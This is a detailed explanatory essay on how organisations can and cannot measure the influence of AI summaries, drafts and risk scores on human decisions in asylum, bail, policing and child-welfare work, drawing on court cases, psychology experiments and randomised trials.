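In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California, and one ruling in the case depended on a missing record. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces its own letter to the patient, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California therefore accepted that the three plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through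 PxDx, and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use. This was reasonable on the evidence before the court, but the inference holds only if a letter always goes out, and patients can hardly check that from outside.

The judge let other plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead, given that Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which mentions a trial date of 30 November 2027. The plaintiffs want to represent three million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class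 In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### What each kind of entry supports

Five kinds of entry do most of the work when someone reconstructs a case.

| Entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output opened | The output was on the user's screen at that time | Whether he read it |
| Time on screen | The longest he can have spent reading it there | Whether he was reading or on the telephone |
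| Text kept | Wording in the final document matches the AI's draft | Whether he agreed with it or never looked at it, and whether the meaning survived |
| Order of actions | He opened the summary before the evidence, or after it | What he already knew about the case, and why he chose that order |
| Reason given | The grounds on which the organisation will defend the decision | Whether those grounds persuaded him, or he found them afterwards |

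Entries like these are better for ruling things out than for establishing them. If a user had a 50-page transcript open for forty seconds and had no other copy, he did not read it. If he had it open for an hour, he may have read it all or been away from his desk. Similarly, an official who finished the transcript before he first opened the summary can't have had the summary in mind while he read, but opening the summary first doesn't show that it influenced his reading.

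The reason given is the only one of the five entries that the user writes, and often the only one a court sees. It is worth comparing with the other four. For example, if a refusal letter relies on a document the official never opened, the official was either careless or relied on someone else's account of it, possibly the AI's.

### When 95% of a draft survives

A *text-overlap measure* expresses how much of an AI draft is left in the final text. The simplest version counts words:

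$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words of the draft kept in the final text}}{\text{all words in the draft}}$$

Suppose that a police drafting tool produces this sentence: "When I asked the driver whether I could look in his bag, he refused and put it on the seat." The officer changes "refused" to "agreed", reversing the point on which the legality of the search may depend, and signs. Nineteen of the twenty words are unchanged, so the overlap is 95%. A supervisor who sees only that figure would probably conclude that the officer accepted the draft almost as written.

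The figure also can't show whether the change was honest. Suppose the officer on the recording asked "Do you mind if I look in your bag?" and the driver said "No". The model took this as a refusal, but the driver may well have meant that he didn't mind. In that case the officer checked the draft carefully and corrected a mistake, which the 95% figure doesn't show. If the driver had said "No, you can't", the same edit would be a false statement in an official report. A reviewer needs the draft, the final text and the recording to tell which happened.

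This formula ignores insertions, so C14 in case K-2207, who kept all ten words he pasted from the summary and added "safely", would score 100%. A low overlap can also mislead, because an officer who rewords every sentence in his own style may leave all the facts as the AI stated them. When Axon's software checks for a minimum amount of editing, it counts words the officer has only moved as changed. Showing a reviewer the changed words would be better, since it takes only a few seconds to notice that "refused" has become "agreed".

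### Why finding an omission takes two documents

Omissions from a summary are harder to detect than false statements, because a reader may doubt a false statement and look it up, but an omission leaves no trace in the summary. In K-2207, the sentence about the second city reads well without the husband's cousins, and only someone with the interview transcript could discover that they are missing. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the summary mentioned them, so an organisation has to keep both the source and the exact summary that the user saw. Somebody then has to compare the two and judge which missing facts mattered, since every summary leaves out most of its source.

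If a department turns on one of the retention settings in Axon's Draft One, the software deletes a stored draft once all the recordings behind it have reached the end of their own retention period. If the setting is off, the software keeps the draft indefinitely, but the recordings may still be deleted, and with them the only evidence of what the draft left out. California's section 13663 requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but doesn't itself require anyone to keep the footage for as long as the report.

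Information may also be lost before it reaches the AI. Draft One works from an automatic transcript of the audio, which can contain misheard words and omits silent gestures seen on the video. Comparing the draft with the transcript would reveal neither problem. The reviewer would need to listen to the recording to find misheard words and watch it to find missing gestures.

### Chatbots outside the official system

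All of this assumes that the user worked with a tool connected to the organisation's log. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders that staff had prepared with public chatbots. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities lawsuit included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Judge Henry Wingate's order on a Mississippi law about diversity programmes in schools named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

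The court's filing system would have recorded each order as an ordinary document from the judge's chambers. The cases came to light because lawyers in them read the orders closely and found plain errors. A chatbot draft with real quotations and the right names would probably have attracted no attention, however much it had contributed to the reasoning. A search of the official log for AI use would have found nothing, whether or not the draft contained errors. Any record of what the intern and the clerk typed, and the replies they got, would most likely be in their accounts with the chatbot companies.

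## Why can a log not say whether the AI changed the decision?

In the constructed case K-2207, the summary's influence is the difference between two decisions on the same claim. The first is the refusal C14 made after opening the summary. The second is the decision he would have made on 9 June if the summary tool had been down and he had worked from the transcript alone. He never made the second decision, so no software could log it.

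The log doesn't show whether C14 would have decided differently without the summary's wording in his head. He might have paused at page 31, where the claimant explains about her husband's cousins, and granted the claim. Or he might have read that page carefully, concluded that the police in the second city would protect her, and refused anyway. The office can't find out by giving him the file again without the summary, because he now remembers it. A colleague could decide the claim afresh, but two officials can disagree even when no AI is involved.

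### What a 92% agreement rate leaves open

If an office's tool makes recommendations, the office can use the log to calculate the *agreement rate* over thousands of cases, which is the share in which the decision matches the recommendation. But the office could not tell from a rate of, say, 92% whether experienced staff find the tool sound or approve whatever it produces.

Take a tool that recommends either "detain" or "release" in every case, and a user who must choose one of the two. In a share $r$ of cases, he follows the tool outright. In the rest he judges for himself, as if he had not seen the recommendation, and happens to match it in a share $q$ of them. This $q$ is the *unaided agreement*, the share of cases in which users would have matched the recommendation without seeing it. The agreement rate $a$ is then

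$$a = r + (1 - r)q$$

When the user follows the tool outright, the tool changes his decision only if he would otherwise have decided differently, which is true of a share $1 - q$ of those cases. So the share of all decisions that the tool changed is

$$r(1 - q) = a - q$$

(Multiplying out the first formula gives $a = r + q - rq$, and subtracting $q$ leaves $r - rq$, which is $r(1 - q)$.)

The log can provide $a$ but not $q$, because $q$ describes decisions that nobody made. The table shows how much this matters for three hypothetical offices, each with 1,000 cases and an agreement rate of 92%.

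| Unaided agreement ($q$) | Followed outright ($r$) | Share of decisions changed | Decisions changed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 12% | 120 |
| 60% | 80% | 32% | 320 |

In the first office, users never defer to the tool, and it changes no outcomes. In the third, they defer in four cases out of five, and the tool changes almost a third of all outcomes. Yet each office's log shows 920 matches and 80 overrides. More detailed logging wouldn't distinguish the offices either, because even a record of every user's eye movements would cover only decisions made with the recommendation on the screen.

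The derivation assumes that $q$ is the same in cases where users defer and cases where they don't. This is probably false, since a tired official may defer most in difficult cases, where he was least likely to match the tool on his own. The result $a - q$ doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is just the share of decisions that match the tool when officials have it minus the share that match when they don't.

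A more important assumption is that the AI's recommendation never leads an official to decide against it. An official who distrusts the software might release someone he would otherwise have detained, because a recommendation to detain made him look harder for reasons not to. Suppose officials without the tool would agree with its recommendation in 80% of 1,000 cases, and that seeing the recommendation makes them switch to agreeing in 160 cases and to disagreeing in 40. Agreement rises from 800 cases to 920, so $a - q$ is 12%, but the tool changed 200 decisions, or 20%. In general, $a - q$ measures the net movement towards the tool's recommendations, so the true share of changed decisions can be higher but not lower.

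Someone also has to define "without the output". If C14's office had no summary tool, it might allow him more time with each transcript, and that alone could make his decisions better or worse. The comparison is only clear if everything else, including the time allowed, stays the same.

An office can estimate $q$ only by getting some decisions from users who haven't seen the output, for instance by withholding the output in randomly chosen cases. For a summary or a search answer, the log doesn't even give an agreement rate, because neither recommends an outcome.

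### Asking the official

An easier remedy would be to ask on the decision form whether the AI output affected the decision, and if so, how. The Home Office did something similar when it interviewed users of its summary tool, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced them. But there are good reasons to be cautious about such answers, even honest ones.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. They concluded that people often can't observe what caused their behaviour. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly cause such a decision, much as an outsider would. They tend to be right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. On this account, C14 could probably report correctly that a search answer about the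 police had changed his mind, but he would be much less likely to notice if the order of sentences in a summary had changed it.

One experiment in their review, by Bem and McConnell, is particularly relevant to the missing entry at 10:41. A week after recording their opinions in a questionnaire, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, in conditions that typically shift opinions towards the essay. They were then asked to recall what they had thought a week earlier. Their opinions had moved substantially, but they reported that they had thought the same all along. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. So if the office asks C14 at 14:31 what he thought of the claim before he opened the summary, he may sincerely describe the view he holds at 14:31 instead.

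In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, shop customers compared items of clothing laid out in a row and chose the one on the far right four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the fabric and similar qualities, and none mentioned the position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers have wrongly taken this as evidence that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, because they mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A separate reanalysis of another early experiment found that its participants did have some access to their own reasons. These objections have some force, since a customer may well know that she liked the fabric without knowing that its position helped her to like it. But an office that wants to measure a summary's influence needs to know what made a reason persuasive. C14 might truthfully report that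 the eight months in the second city persuaded him, without knowing that the summary's wording had made them persuasive.

People can even give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included suspicions they reported afterwards. Most explained the choice as if they had made it. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the face they had picked was blonde.

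Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations for choices that nobody had tampered with. A supervisor who judges a recorded reason by how specific and assured it sounds would therefore have had little basis for telling them apart. The same laboratory repeated the trick with jam and tea at a market. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports that shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

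Applying these percentages to asylum decisions would be a mistake, because little depends on which face or jam somebody prefers, whereas an official has a file to consult and knows that a lawyer may read his reasons. An official who had granted a claim would surely notice a refusal letter with his name on it. But the experiments do show that a fluent reason isn't evidence of how the person reached the decision.

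Asking the AI tool doesn't help either. If C14 types "Why did you leave out the cousins?", a language model generates an answer much as it generated the summary, by producing text that fits the text it has been given. The answer might be the one-page limit, which may even be correct, but it doesn't come from a record of how the model produced the summary, and the model could give an equally reasonable answer if the cause were something else. Even a correct answer would explain only the summary and wouldn't show whether C14 would have granted the claim if he had never seen it.

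### Judges, dice and overrides

For numerical decisions, such as the length of a sentence, there is more direct evidence that legal professionals can be influenced by something they consider irrelevant. *Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested this effect on German legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

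*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes these experiments. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a realistic file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which they were told was a random number. Those who saw nine months gave higher sentences. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. The higher number again led to higher sentences, although 79% of participants said the demand was not relevant to their decision.

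The experiment compares groups, so it doesn't show that any particular lawyer was mistaken about himself. Some of the 79% who called the number irrelevant may have ignored it completely. Englich suggests that some of the other 21% may have realised that the dice had affected them, since the researchers asked the question after the sentencing. The researchers could detect an influence only because they had given different people different numbers for the same file.

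In a related study, defence lawyers read a file on an alleged rape in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months, and then recommended a sentence. They recommended higher sentences after the higher demand. When the researchers asked about their strategy, none said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor. They described several strategies, such as asking for the lowest possible sentence. Lawyers who said this may have been telling the truth, if the prosecutor's number had shifted their sense of how low a sentence was possible.

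*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts overrides as evidence of independent judgment. Suppose a sentencing tool recommends 34 months and the judge imposes 28. The log records an override. If she would have imposed 20 months on her own, the tool added eight months to the sentence, but the office will count the case as one where she rejected the tool's advice.

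Anchoring in general is well supported. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues) combined 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. Anchors moved decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, though there were signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) found similar effects in hypothetical cases given to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to express them in months instead of years. If that carries over to software, the units on the screen could affect an outcome, and a log that stores only the tool's recommendation wouldn't record those units.

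The details are less certain. Independent replications of the dice experiment are hard to find. Englich also relies on experiments in which numbers flashed too briefly to notice appeared to shift people's estimates. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that two close, preregistered replications in 2021 found no such effect. Later work has also undermined Englich's preferred explanation, that a high number brings incriminating facts to mind. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results from many fields, finds a large effect overall even after allowing for publication bias, but a weak or absent one for numbers that people just happen to see. So a case number in the corner of the screen probably doesn't influence a judge, but a recommended sentence is more likely to, because she is supposed to compare it with her own.

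None of these experiments used AI, and a decision to grant or refuse asylum isn't a number. The experiments apply most directly to tools that suggest a criminal sentence, a bail amount or a risk score. They apply to summaries only by analogy, though the analogy seems reasonable.

### What the caseworkers said aloud

Real deliberations give a better idea of what logs miss. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly assigned subset of the reports, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Teams were supposed to discuss the report before looking at the score, and then make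 the final decision.

A log would show that a caseworker opened the score and that the team then decided, but the transcripts show that teams responded to scores in several quite different ways. When a score matched what they already thought, they remarked on it and moved on to the next report. They found middling scores useless. Sometimes they made a game of guessing the score. One caseworker guessed 8 and, after a brief exchange about the family's history, stuck with 8. When a high or low score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to old reports or to a parent's drinking.

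The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might have come from scratching, and they revised the decision. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. The score was 20, and a caseworker said she was uncomfortable. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation. A log organised by case number could easily miss this part of the score's effect, because the message went to other people about another file.

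Across all the decisions, Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant association between scores and outcomes. An analyst with only the log could have run the same test and might have wrongly concluded that the scores had no effect. The analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a team decides against investigating and then opens a score of 2, the log shows a low score followed by a matching decision, so the team appears to have followed the score. The transcript shows that the team decided before anyone saw it.

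The transcripts can separate these cases because, unlike K-2207, they include the users' view before they saw the output. That view wasn't fully unaided, because the caseworkers knew a score was coming, and one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". The caseworkers also knew researchers were recording them, and the recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, so the two changed decisions are a poor guide to how often scores change decisions elsewhere. A larger trial of the same tool found suggestive evidence that access to scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

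Few offices could routinely film every discussion, and families might not want them to. The agreement with the county requires the researchers to destroy their data when it ends.

### Reasons as commitments

Recording an official's reasons can still be useful even if they didn't cause the decision, because the official commits to something that other people can check.

C14 wrote that the claimant "lived safely in a second city for eight months and can return there". The claimant's lawyer can use page 31 of the transcript to show that the claimant never went outside because people were looking for her. If the refusal depends on C14's sentence, it should be overturned. The lawyer doesn't need to know whether he wrote it because of the summary, tiredness or a general suspicion of such claims. A log entry showing that he opened the summary at 10:42 gives the lawyer no argument as strong.

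A reviewer can also check the reasons given for departing from an AI output. Some of the Colorado caseworkers expected a high score where a parent had a criminal record, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. If a caseworker writes that she disregarded a score because the father's arrests had inflated it, a reviewer can see from the model's list of factors that she was wrong. The reviewer still won't know whether this was her real reason, but he will know that it doesn't justify the decision.

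An official who gives a reason also commits himself to applying it in later cases. If C14 treats eight months in another city as enough to refuse one claimant, he should count it against the next claimant in the same circumstances, and a reviewer can ask him to explain if he doesn't. This works less well for vague reasons, such as "the account is not credible", and an official who expects a challenge has some incentive to write those.

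Such checks will not detect all of the AI's influence. Suppose C14 had instead written that the police in the second city would protect the claimant, and the evidence reasonably supported this. That reason would survive an appeal, but he might have granted the claim if the summary had mentioned the cousins, because he would then have asked whether the police could protect her from men already searching for her there.

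## How can the AI's influence on decisions be measured?

An office has several ways to get comparable decisions that its staff made without the AI tool. Nearly all of them measure an average effect over many cases, so they can show that summaries lower the grant rate but not whether the claimant in K-2207 was denied refugee status because of a summary.

### Recording the user's view first

The exception is to ask the user for a decision before he sees the output. In an asylum office, this could work as follows:

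1. The official reads the interview transcript and the other evidence.
2. He enters a provisional decision, grant or refuse, and how sure he is.
3. The software locks this entry and only then lets him open the summary.
4. He enters his final decision.

The log must record the provisional and final decisions with their times, so that a reviewer can confirm the order. The office then counts how often the two decisions differ. If the log for K-2207 contained a provisional entry reading "grant, fairly sure", followed by the refusal, the claimant's lawyer would have good reason to ask what happened in between.

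Officials sometimes change their minds on a second look even without AI, so comparing their decisions before and after they see its output can overstate its influence. An office can estimate how often this happens by asking some officials to decide twice with no AI output in between. The comparison is also likely to miss some of the AI's influence, because an official who has just put a decision in writing may be reluctant to change it.

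A bigger problem is that this procedure changes the influence it is meant to measure. C14 opened the summary before the transcript, so the summary may have shaped how he read the claimant's account. An official who has already read the transcript and formed a view can only use the summary as a second opinion. The procedure suits risk scores better, since users can more easily read a file without a score than without a summary.

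### Withholding the output at random

An office can instead withhold the output in randomly chosen cases, which lets officials work in their usual order. The office runs the AI on every case and stores the output, but a random draw determines whether the user can see it. Cases where the output is stored but hidden are examples of *silent deployment*. The log must record the output, the software version, the result of the draw, and whether the user opened the output when it was available.

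A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows what an office would lose by switching the tool off in half of its cases, although that would be simpler. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there can release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail (a deposit). The tool in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

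*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which began in 2017. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't choose which group a case went into.

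The results so far cover 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge imposed a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout (74.8%) and in 705 of 948 cases with it (74.4%). These similar totals don't rule out an effect of the printout on individual decisions. The staff had also calculated recommendations for the odd-numbered cases, which had no printout, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups.

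| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the printout | Cases with the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. A log can't normally supply the first figure, which is the rate of unaided agreement. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the net movement towards the recommendations, and with a standard error of 2.0 points it is unlikely to be due to chance. The printout raised the share of people who had to pay cash bail from 43% to 52% when the formula recommended cash bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% when the formula recommended a signature bond. These changes cancelled out in the totals.

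Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because if the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment solves part of it, because each group should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If fewer of these people get a signature bond in one group, more of them must have been required to pay cash bail, though nobody can identify them. The share of people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it.

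Overall, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also found that following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. So the printout probably influenced the judge without helping much.

These interim results cover a single judge. The printout also listed the person's age and criminal history, so the trial measured the effect of the whole printout, not of the recommendation alone.

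### Outcomes can change without closer agreement

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a larger trial in one of Colorado's biggest counties, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, as the Douglas County tool does. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to a group whose scores were available to the team or a control group whose scores were not. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again, so the team generally had no scores for control households throughout the trial.

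Teams with access to the score investigated about as many children as teams without it, and their investigation rate for high-scoring children barely changed. But children in the group with access had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child from an average of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046).

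The evidence is promising but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries in a January 2025 draft, and their estimate has since shrunk. They specified the six components of the index in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals from home.

If the effect is real, it is probably because teams chose more wisely which families to investigate. The score summarises a family's history but leaves out the new allegation, so the team may have had more freedom to discuss what had changed. Teams with access to the score mentioned urgency, past events or new circumstances in their notes 4.3 percentage points more often. Investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited, an increase of 5 percentage points from 6%. Children whom teams decided not to investigate later had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits than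 their counterparts in the control group.

An office that measured influence by how closely decisions followed the scores would have missed all of this. In Dane County, by contrast, decisions moved closer to the recommendations but did not become detectably more accurate. Measuring agreement is therefore a poor substitute for comparing what happens to people with and without the tool.

Other offices may respond differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest scores and changed little for the rest, so supervisors there acted more in line with the score.

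The Colorado trial also shows why the log must record whether anyone opened the tool. An earlier draft reported that access to the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills later learned from the discussion notes that the sample included 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where workers never consulted the score. The odd result disappeared when they removed these children from the sample. Removing them is sound as long as a household's random assignment did not affect whether its report went to an overflow meeting.

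Comparing cases where users opened the tool with cases where they didn't would be a mistake. Users may open it mostly in difficult cases, and the comparison would then confuse the tool's effect with the difficulty of the case. Grimon and Mills compared all the households in their sample by whether the score was available, even though teams recorded looking at it in only 73% of the decisions where they could see it.

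### When users adapt to the tool

The judge in Dane County alternated between cases with a printout and cases without one. This gives a fair comparison if each decision is independent of the ones before it. But a user may come to trust a tool more, tire of it, or lose the habit of working without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that account for such changes.

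Suppose an office introduced a tool a year ago, and the share of correct decisions this month depends on an official's experience with it. These figures are invented:

| Official's experience with the tool | Correct decisions this month |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Gets it now for the first time | 78% |
| Has had it all year | 72% |
| Had it all year and has just lost it | 66% |

- The *global effect* compares officials who have had the tool all year with those who have never had it: 72 − 70 = 2 points.
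- The *immediate effect* compares officials who have just got it with those who have never had it: 78 − 70 = 8 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares officials who have had it all year with those who have just got it: 72 − 78 = −6 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares officials who have just lost it with those who have never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a short pilot would find a gain of 8 points, but only 2 would remain after a year. The decline could mean that officials now accept whatever the tool produces, or that they have stopped paying attention to it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users to find out which. If the tool makes recommendations, the log can also help, because the agreement rate should rise if officials accept everything and fall if they ignore the tool.

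The negative skilling effect means that officials have become worse at working unaided. That is bad for user oversight, because officials need the same skills to check an AI output as to work without one.

An asylum office may not be able to say which decisions are correct, but it can compare grant rates in the same way.

Randomising single cases can't separate these effects, and it can also get the global effect wrong. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, users develop automation bias. When a user can see the recommendation, his chance of agreeing with it is

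$$q_0 + \beta_Z + \beta_S S$$

Here $q_0$ is the unaided agreement, $\beta_Z$ is the immediate increase from seeing the recommendation, and $\beta_S$ is the extra increase that builds up with use. $S$ measures recent exposure, from 0 for a new user to 1 for someone who has long had the tool in every case.

Suppose $q_0$ is 60%, $\beta_Z$ is 20 points and $\beta_S$ is 10 points. With the tool in every case, agreement eventually reaches 90%. In a trial that shows the recommendation in half the cases, $S$ settles at around one half, so agreement in those cases reaches only 85%. The office would conclude that the tool raises agreement by 25 points, but using it in every case would raise agreement by 30.

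The effect on accuracy depends on how good the tool is. If a share $\mu$ of its recommendations are correct and the trial shows them in a share $p$ of cases, then a long trial misses an effect of

$$(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta_S$$

This is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 points of benefit for a tool that is right 90% of the time. It is −2 points for one that is right only 30% of the time, so the trial would understate the harm. If users instead tire of a mostly accurate tool and start to ignore it, the trial would overstate the benefit.

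Users do seem to adapt in practice. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that a score's effects on child protection decisions faded over time. Yet when Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, they found that only 51 (18.6%) examined how effects change with repeated use or persist after the tool is gone. All 274 included people who used the tool more than once. (An AI tool did the initial search and data extraction for this review. A human reviewer then corrected its answer on repeated use for 36 trials, so the count may not be exact.)

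### Randomising users

The main alternative is to randomise officials, so that some always have the tool and others never do. Comparing the two groups gives the global effect directly. Wang and Baiocchi found that 189 of the 274 trials assigned decision-makers in this or a similar way. The log needs to record who made each decision, which group they were in and how long they had had the tool. It can't show whether an official without the tool asked a colleague to run a search for them, so it may be better to randomise whole offices.

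This approach can't separate the immediate effect from habituation. For that, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design, which randomly assigns officials to one of four patterns:

1. Some have the tool throughout.
2. Some never have it.
3. Some start without it and get it on different dates.
4. Some start with it and lose it on different dates.

In any month after the first, the office has officials with each of the four kinds of experience in the table above. It can estimate the skilling effect, for instance, by comparing officials who lost the tool that month with those who have not yet had it.

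However, each comparison in the stepped design uses only some of the officials. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the design needed about 175 officials to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising single cases when users adapted strongly, and almost 3,700 when they adapted weakly. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. The design also assumes that the tool recommends a single decision and doesn't change during the trial. Large language models fall outside this scope, though the same concerns about adaptation apply to them. If an office changed the prompt halfway through to shorten its summaries, as in the constructed log, it could mistake the effect of that change for habituation.

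### Introducing the tool in stages

Offices often introduce software one team at a time, which makes its effect easier to measure if they choose the order at random. They log the date each team gets the tool, then compare teams that have it with teams still waiting in the same month. Comparing the same team before and after it gets the tool is weaker evidence, because a new policy on a particular country could change grant rates for all teams over the same period.

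If managers choose the order instead, the most enthusiastic teams may go first, and the office can't separate the effect of their enthusiasm from the effect of the tool. Once every team has the tool, no comparison group is left for measuring long-term effects. All Home Office asylum decision-makers already have the search tool APS, so it is too late to stage its first introduction, but the Home Office could introduce a major new version in stages.

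### Comparisons that arise without a trial

If software attaches a label at a certain score, an analyst can estimate the label's effect by comparing cases just above and below that threshold. Suppose a benefit agency's tool marks claims that score 70 or more as "high risk". Claims that score 69 should be nearly identical to those that score 70, so if officers investigate 30% of the first group and 45% of the second, the label probably causes most of the difference. For this comparison, the log must record the exact score, the threshold in force at the time and the label the officer saw.

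This requires no withholding, but it measures only the label's effect on borderline claims. It reveals little about a claim that scores 95, or about what officers would do without the tool. It also fails if staff can adjust a score to cross the threshold, or if a score of 70 triggers something else, such as a second reviewer. Summaries have no threshold, so the method doesn't apply to them.

Technical limitations can also create a comparison by accident. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the case management system could display a child's risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 to compare how decisions changed in the two kinds of meeting. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the score had no such effect on higher-risk ones. This method accounts for differences between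 morning and afternoon meetings that stay constant over time. The comparison could be misleading if those differences changed, for example because schools began sending more of their reports in time for the afternoon meetings.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose an asylum office grants 50% of claims without an AI summary tool and wants to know whether the tool lowers this to 48%. The difference matters because 200 more people would be refused in every 10,000 claims. But chance alone can easily produce a two-point gap between small groups of claims.

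The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and to want an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting the effect if it exists. For grant rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.50$ and $p_2 = 0.48$, the result is about 9,800 cases in each group.

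| Grant rate without the tool | Grant rate with the tool | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | about 390 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 48% | about 9,800 |
| 50% | 49% | about 39,200 |

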